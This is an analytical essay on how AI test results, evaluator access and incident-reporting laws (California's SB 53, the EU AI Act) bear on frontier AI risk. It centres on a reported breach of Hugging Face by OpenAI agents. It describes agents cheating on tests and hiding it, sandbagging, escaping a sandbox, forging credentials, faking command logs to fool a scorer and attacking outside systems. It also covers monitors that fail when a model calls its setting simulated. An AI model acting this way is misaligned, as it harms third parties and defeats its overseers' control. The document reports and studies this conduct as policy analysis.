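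Developers' rankings also differ between tests. AISI found more cheating by OpenAI's models than by Anthropic's, whereas OpenAI's newer models did best in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved its training, or the two sets of tests may measure different things. Running the same models through both, and comparing the results with logs of ordinary use, would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, a high rate in a staged scenario is good evidence that a hazard exists, but not of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

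### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, finding no misconduct in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises nine in ten. Of 300 runs without misconduct, only 30 then count as evidence, and by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate of misconduct in real use rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, the 300 runs set no upper bound.

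Measurements of this ability are still crude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. According to the trade news site Forkast, in about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was entirely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that guesses the wrong purpose may fail to hide the behaviour being tested but is still not acting as it would for an ordinary user.

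Testers can't measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often it mentions this in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to keep that awareness internal. AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning, and presumably they can leave out their suspicions too. Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was no more reliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the institute's published capability results, but their review can't rule out cheating they failed to notice.

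Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result weaker evidence. A model that thinks the chess game is a puzzle may assume that hacking it is the intended solution. AISI noticed that models often described forbidden actions as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Cheating after being clearly told not to, as in the Dreadnode study, is therefore stronger evidence of a bad disposition than anything o3 did at chess.

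### Who tests, and what they can publish

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA points out. Outsiders mostly have access only to public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A developer that grants deeper access usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers then cannot know whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

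Selective publication invalidates the calculation above. Suppose a company hires five teams, and each makes 300 independent attempts on a safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Any one team has about a 5% chance of finding nothing, but the chance that at least one of the five finds nothing is about 22%. If the company publishes a clean report and withholds the others, readers who apply the rule of three will be misled more than four times as often as they expect.

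Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning the model.

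In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

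The first results show how much can still go unpublished. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which one of Anthropic's thresholds covers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public with little evidence for judging METR's conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

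Doubts about such arrangements are common. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible but incomplete, because an evaluator that needs continued access risks losing it by publishing an unwelcome finding.

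Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. In its original review in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to write such a review, though one review does not prove that evaluators are independent.

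Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far an audit can be trusted. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving full reports to companies' boards, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets redacted ones. A regulator could then examine the evidence itself before deciding whether to act. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for evaluators to escalate concerns. Without such a route, evaluators could find a serious problem and have nobody outside the company to tell. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that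 embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Should the law discount elicited misconduct?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but it excludes cases where a model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception. That is the right choice for counting incidents, because if every failure elicited by a test counted, a developer that ran ten thousand tests would look more dangerous than one that ran ten, and the easiest way to keep a clean record would be to stop testing.

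Elicited behaviour is still evidence. Toxicologists deliberately give laboratory animals high doses to provoke harm, and the European Medicines Agency accepts a toxic effect in animals as grounds for identifying a potential risk. Regulators do not use the animal results to estimate how many patients have been harmed, but they expect the manufacturer to follow them up.

The boundary is also hard to draw, because the same conduct could fall on either side depending on what the tester was looking for. AISI designed its tests to measure hacking skill and found cheating incidentally, so the exclusion's wording would not obviously cover its findings. The same is true of the unauthorised online actions by test agents that Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Gray Swan's scenarios, by contrast, are designed to catch cheating.

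A better rule would keep staged failures out of the incident count but require developers to include them in their assessments of catastrophic risk, along with the number of runs, the failure rate and a description of the setting. If a model deceived its overseers in 1% of test runs in one release and 10% of runs of the same tests in a later release, a regulator could then ask the developer to explain the change before anything similar happened outside a test.

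## Incident reports and the breach of Hugging Face

Sceptics can always call red-teaming findings contrived because red-teamers arrange the situations they study, whereas an incident report describes a failure that nobody arranged. Regulators can rely on seeing such reports only if the law requires developers to file them, and legislators have mostly required reports of incidents that injure people or cause enormous damage. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was physically injured, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to them.

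### What developers must report

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
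- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The other three produce inconsistent results. A developer would have to report an escaped model that broke one person's wrist, but not one that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer, because catastrophic damage starts above $1 billion. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the state, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt.

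The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Act exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the office doesn't have to publish annual anonymised summaries until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any company has filed a report.

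New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had a broader test that covered several kinds of event if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. None of these required an injury. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's but kept New York's shorter 72-hour deadline. California, New York and Illinois now define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

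The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) sets out. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

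These thresholds are far lower than California's definition of catastrophe, since one seriously ill person is enough, but they still describe harm that has already happened. DLA Piper also reports broad industry criticism of their vague wording. Under draft guidance from the European Commission, interference with fundamental rights would count only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

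### From a test to a break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, the trouble began during training in May. On 12 May an agent that OpenAI meant to work alone left a note for other agents on an internal server. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access. Agents took administrator control of the server on 26 June. An alert the next day led staff to the message board the agents had improvised, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

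A day later the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later reconstructed what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The attack was mainly meant to reveal how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them. They believed that the scorer checked how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

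Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. An alert about unusual activity that day prompted OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident".

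OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach.

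Some commentators blame the test environment. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the recent escapes, and that the models did not outsmart the people overseeing them. The dismissed alert and the missing monitors support his argument. But the agents also found and combined several previously unknown software flaws, which meeting an old standard would not have removed. Either way, a regulator would want to hear of the breach, because it is evidence that a leading developer's precautions remove less of the expected loss than people had assumed, which lowers *r* in the earlier formula. If Thallam is wrong, the breach is also evidence of a greater hazard.

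### The limits of the outside investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, how they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not examine whether similar incidents had occurred or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the model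 mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

METR was unusually open about other weaknesses. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

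The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the company. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. OpenAI's technical report gives some of the dates, including that of the dismissed alert, but CrowdStrike, the security firm that validated its key findings, was working for OpenAI. To judge the company's conduct, a regulator would need powers that METR did not have.

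### Whether California's law applied

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time.

Snow was clearly right about the three clauses that require harm. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense, but they had not injured anybody. No public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, and neither OpenAI nor METR reported that anyone had stolen a model's weights.

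The clause on deception is harder to apply, because the breach would have to meet every part of it. When Arnold and Llerena examined the clause in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report gave evidence that some had. At least a fifth of the agents in its sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and some developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. METR found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests of the method, though METR could not rule out having missed larger ones.

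It is less clear that the agents were deceiving "the frontier developer", as the statute requires. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed faking their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company could argue that fooling a scorer is only cheating on a test. But the statute does not mention intent to fool a human, and developers rely on scorers and logs to find out what their models do. An employee who falsified a machine's log would be deceiving the employer, even if no manager read it.

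The agents also forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls. The Act does not define "deceptive technique", so it is unclear whether this counts as one. Counting it would make the clause cover many ordinary hacks, but excluding it would let a model break through its developer's controls without triggering a report, as long as it never lied to a person.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The law's text supports their reading, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. If the exception covered every safety test, a developer could avoid reporting any deception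 it discovered while testing for something else.

Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. They point out that the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Except in scale, though, the conduct matched California's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways: it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the models evaded their developer's control. OpenAI publicly called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible, so it would be awkward for the company to maintain that the breach demonstrated no material increase in risk.

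The wording is also somewhat confusing, because an incident usually reveals a risk that already existed. OpenAI's agents were as dangerous on 1 July as they were on 11 July. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to how learning of the event would change what a reasonable person believes. On that reading, the breach probably qualifies, since few people outside OpenAI would have guessed that hundreds of its agents would work together to attack another company.

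Requiring every part of a test like this to be met makes it easier for a company to justify not reporting. Suppose the company's lawyer thinks each of the three parts (deception of the developer, no applicable exception, and materially increased risk) is 60% likely to be met, and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the lawyer can advise against reporting even though each part is more likely than not to be met.

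If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report it ended on 4 August. METR published the best available evidence on deception on 26 August, 22 days after that deadline and 16 days after Snow gave his opinion. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to know, before they report, things that the report should help establish. On the evidence now public, the clause on deception could well have applied, but a company or an official could reasonably have concluded at the time that it did not.

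New York's discarded test would have been much easier to apply. The agents acted autonomously and not at a user's request, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly. The only real question would have been whether the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### California's defence of its threshold

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is fair, because some incidents, such as the theft of payroll records with a fake email, have no bearing on whether the company's models are dangerous. An office that received hundreds of such reports might also overlook an important one.

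But it is a weak defence of this particular result, because at Hugging Face the model was the attacker. A rule requiring a report whenever a developer's model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system would cover the breach but not the stolen payroll.

The threshold is also high for such a small duty. Suppose a report costs a company $10,000 in staff time, and warning the authorities reduces the expected loss from a $1 billion harm by 1%. Then *rL* is $10 million, and the report is worth filing if the probability of the harm is above $10,000 divided by $10 million, or 0.1%. Arnold and Llerena similarly would let light reporting duties cover many kinds of event and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

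Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Because the reports are confidential and the reporting triggers so narrow, a company's silence could mean that nothing happened, that what happened did not qualify, or that the company broke the law.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, although its leaders opposed an earlier, stricter California bill. OpenAI stands to gain, since it already publishes incidents and a stronger law would make its competitors do the same. Still, the state's position is harder to maintain now that the company whose own case fell outside the law agrees that the law is too weak. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach under his own powers.

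### What Europe did with its report

A European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the EU. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. The agents saw some private data, but probably not enough to infringe fundamental rights on the scale that the draft guidance describes. The breach seems most likely to qualify as serious harm to property, if stolen code and credentials count as property and the cost of the clean-up was serious. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the reporting duty was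 evidently meant to cover some of them.

The duty also applies only to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible was never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The duty may still apply in part, because OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. One Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that the Sol agents in the test lacked the safeguards of the version it sells.

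The EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Legal experts consulted for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also question how far the EU's powers extend. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

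The AI Office followed up despite this uncertainty. By 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI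 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The EU's vaguer definition thus produced more information than California's detailed one. A company unsure whether it has to report an incident may well do so if the regulator can ask questions and impose large fines. The EU rules have gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that they do not require an independent investigation after an incident. Companies that report may also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which could discourage reporting, even though the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

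### Late reports and missing reports

Other incidents show how much depends on the company's own choices. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian publication Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

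California's 15-day deadline would not necessarily have shortened that delay, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 also requires the developer to report to the state, or in an emergency to another authority, but does not require it to warn the organisation that the model broke into. The report to the state is confidential, so it would do little to help a victim that needs to change its passwords.

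Independent security researchers found the incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. They reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

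If OpenAI's account is right, the company may not have had to file an incident report, since harmless use of a public website is not a serious incident. Even if the researchers are right that it was an attempted attack, a failed attempt may not lead to any of the EU's four outcomes. Euractiv infers from the missing report that OpenAI may be reading its reporting duty narrowly.

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not, while The Next Web reports that the Commission says OpenAI did. OpenAI may simply have filed late. Outside researchers discovered this takeover too, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it.

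Developers have also reported incidents when no law required it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

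The White House's AI task force responded in October by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report.

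### What a trigger based on harm can detect

A trigger that depends on harm produces few false alarms and gives developers no reason to test less. Officials can also verify a broken bone far more easily than an AI model's deception. Such a trigger is most useful when the harm is visible but its cause is not. If an agent that controlled hospital equipment injured one patient, doctors might blame an ordinary fault, but the authorities would learn from the developer's report that a frontier model had been out of control.

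An incident report adds less when the harm is very large, because a government would already know that 50 people had died. It may not know that a model was involved, but a developer can report that only if it knows. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies established the connection by comparing stolen credentials and finding the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records. A biological attack might leave no such evidence linking the victims to a model.

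Harm-based triggers are weakest at giving warning. The table lists events in the Hugging Face case that a law could have used as triggers instead of harm.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | Around the same time |
| Agents take administrator control of an internal server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; control confirmed on 5 July |
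| Agents break into another company's production systems | 11 July | 20 July |
| Bodily injury or catastrophic damage | Did not happen | Not applicable |

A duty to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days would have required a report by about the middle of June, nearly four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's harm-based clauses cover only injury and damage, so they would never have required a report, even though the agents' conduct became steadily more serious over two months.

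An earlier trigger would produce too many reports, because minor misconduct is so common. At 7.8%, the lowest cheating rate in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, a developer that ran 100,000 tests a week would have 7,800 cases to report each week, more than officials could read. A trigger for near misses therefore has to be limited to serious ones, such as access to systems that the developer does not own.

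The people who first see an incident also have to recognise that it is reportable. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the agents' message board in May did not convey its significance to the leaders who handled the server failure in July. An engineer can tell whether an agent has reached the internet during a test that forbids it, but deciding whether the same event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a lawyer, a safety researcher and much more information than anyone at OpenAI had in May.

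## What near misses and incident counts say about rare disasters

A near miss is useful as a warning only if someone can estimate how close it came to disaster. Nuclear regulators have made such estimates for decades. Most faults at American reactors end in a repair or a routine shutdown, and a severe accident would take several failures together. When a fault does no harm, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore calculate how likely the other failures needed for a severe accident were to follow.

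The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a fault that scores high enough a precursor. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to an expert committee that recommended studying precursors in 1978. The next year, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC set up its programme in response.

### How nuclear regulators score a close call

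An accident starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and damages the reactor core only if every remaining barrier fails. The probability of core damage is the chance of the initiating event multiplied by the chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A plant has a 2% chance each year of losing outside power. If it does, the emergency generators fail one time in 100, a steam-driven cooling pump fails one time in 20, and the staff fail to restore power in time one time in five. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is

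0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000.

If the plant actually loses power, the analyst replaces the 2% with 100%, because that event has happened. The analyst does the same for any barrier that failed that day.

| What happened | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost, generators worked | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power lost, generators failed | 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 100 |
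| Generators broken for 90 days, power never lost | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last row covers a fault that nobody noticed at the time because nobody needed the generators. The 0.005 is the chance of losing power during those 90 days. Strictly, the NRC scores such a fault by how much it added to the usual risk, but the usual risk over 90 days is small enough to ignore.

The NRC generally counts an event with a score of one in a million or more as a precursor, and one with a score of one in 1,000 or more as a significant precursor. The latest significant precursor on its 2024 list happened in 2002 at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Cracks and other damage to the reactor vessel, together with faults in the emergency cooling, gave it a score of about one in 170.

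Scoring events matters because a few of them carry most of the risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. A plain count would weight all 74 equally, even though each of those two was, on average, about 67 times as serious as each of the others.

### Scoring an AI incident the same way

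The method depends on knowing how accidents begin and how often barriers fail. Nuclear engineers know a good deal about both, and the NRC reported no new kinds of component failure in its review of 2015 to 2024. Even so, an early review in the NRC's files noted that the programme relied on subjective measures of significance to pick events, though it called the approach reasonable.

Anthropic's study of its own incidents is the closest thing AI has to a precursor analysis. In four hacking tests, Claude models broke into real systems because a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later simulated parts of the most worrying case, in effect setting the probability of the initiating event to 1, and measured what its models did next. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude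 Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original attacks it studied in depth, and that the filters for autonomous coding would have blocked two. These figures resemble barrier failure rates, but they rest on only three cases, all of which Anthropic already knew about. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real network.

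Multiplying such figures together is risky because the failures may not be independent. During its attack, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. One safeguard, a monitor that read this reasoning, also treated the attack as simulated and would have let it through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly dismisses signs of a real network once in 100 tests and a monitor misses one attack in 20. Both errors would occur together once in 2,000 tests if they were independent, but once in 100 if the argument that misled the model always misled the monitor too.

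The breach of Hugging Face is harder still to score. Several barriers had already failed, and one of the main things still preventing a catastrophe was that the agents' goal was only to pass a test. Nobody knows how often equally skilled agents would have a worse goal. The breach was a very close call if the answer is one time in ten, but not if it is one in a million. A regulator could still rank incidents by how many barriers were left, which doesn't require knowing the probability of a disaster.

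### Why counts of AI incidents are not rates

AI incident databases count harmful events but not opportunities for harm, so trends in their counts don't give a rate. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, has collected more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems. Nobody has a matching count of how often people used those systems without harm.

An incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted as opportunities for an incident, as Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six test runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident in a batch it had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to 481 million records of all kinds and found nothing else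 as severe. That gives a rate of about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower.

Both figures are correct, but neither measures how dangerous the models are. Mythos 5 attacked in most of the simulated repeats, so the real incidents were rare mainly because the faulty set-up was rare.

The largest reported count has the same problem. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count combined successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with internal tests, some of which were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

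Axios took the number of incidents as a sign that the problem was orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew. The number is good evidence that the public record was badly incomplete, but much weaker evidence of danger, because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to the same sources. Thirty thousand incidents would be 10% of 300,000 runs but 1% of three million.

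Which incidents appear in public databases also depends on who looks for them and reports them. As GovAI points out, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms that their agents had breached. Strange or alarming cases attract reporters, and one well-publicised case leads them to look for others. An inconspicuous fault in a company's accounts may never reach a database.

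Definitions of an AI "incident" vary too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025. It counts near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD's definition requires harm. A third definition, in the voluntary US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department probably count under this third definition, but under the OECD's they would be a hazard at most, since the department processed none of them.

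Better detection can make an industry look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 serious episodes in one year and detects 10% of them. The next year it has only 500, but new monitors catch 60%. The number of recorded episodes rises from 100 to 300.

Something like this is probably happening now. After its incidents, Anthropic extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI announced six more incidents on the day it introduced a new process for reporting them internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Dixon and Frase (2024) wrote in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that AI incidents were occurring "with growing frequency". Such claims may well be true, but a rising number of reports cannot establish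 them.

Incident counts can also mislead about timing, because some incidents are discovered months after they happen. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and was discovered in August. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which the company noticed in late September. A chart arranged by date of discovery would place the first incident about seven months too late and the second about two months too late.

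A method ecologists use to count fish can partly correct for the incidents a search misses. If one team searches a set of records and finds 40 incidents, and a second team searches the same records independently and finds 50, including 20 that the first team found, then the second team has found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found about half of all incidents, the true total is around 100. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden cases, which is likely when both use similar AI models to read the records. But even a rough estimate of what a search missed would make counts easier to compare from year to year.

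### A few years without a catastrophe

People also cite the fact that frontier AI has caused zero catastrophes so far. Frontier models have been in wide use for only about four years. The rule of three is too rough for so few years, but the exact calculation behind it gives a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Lowering that bound to 1% would take roughly 300 years without one.

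Four years without a disaster are evidence against the most alarming estimates. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 50%, there would be only a one-in-16 chance of four such years in a row. But that chance would be 96% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 99.6% if it were 0.1%. A regulator therefore can't use the record to determine whether the yearly risk is above or below 1%.

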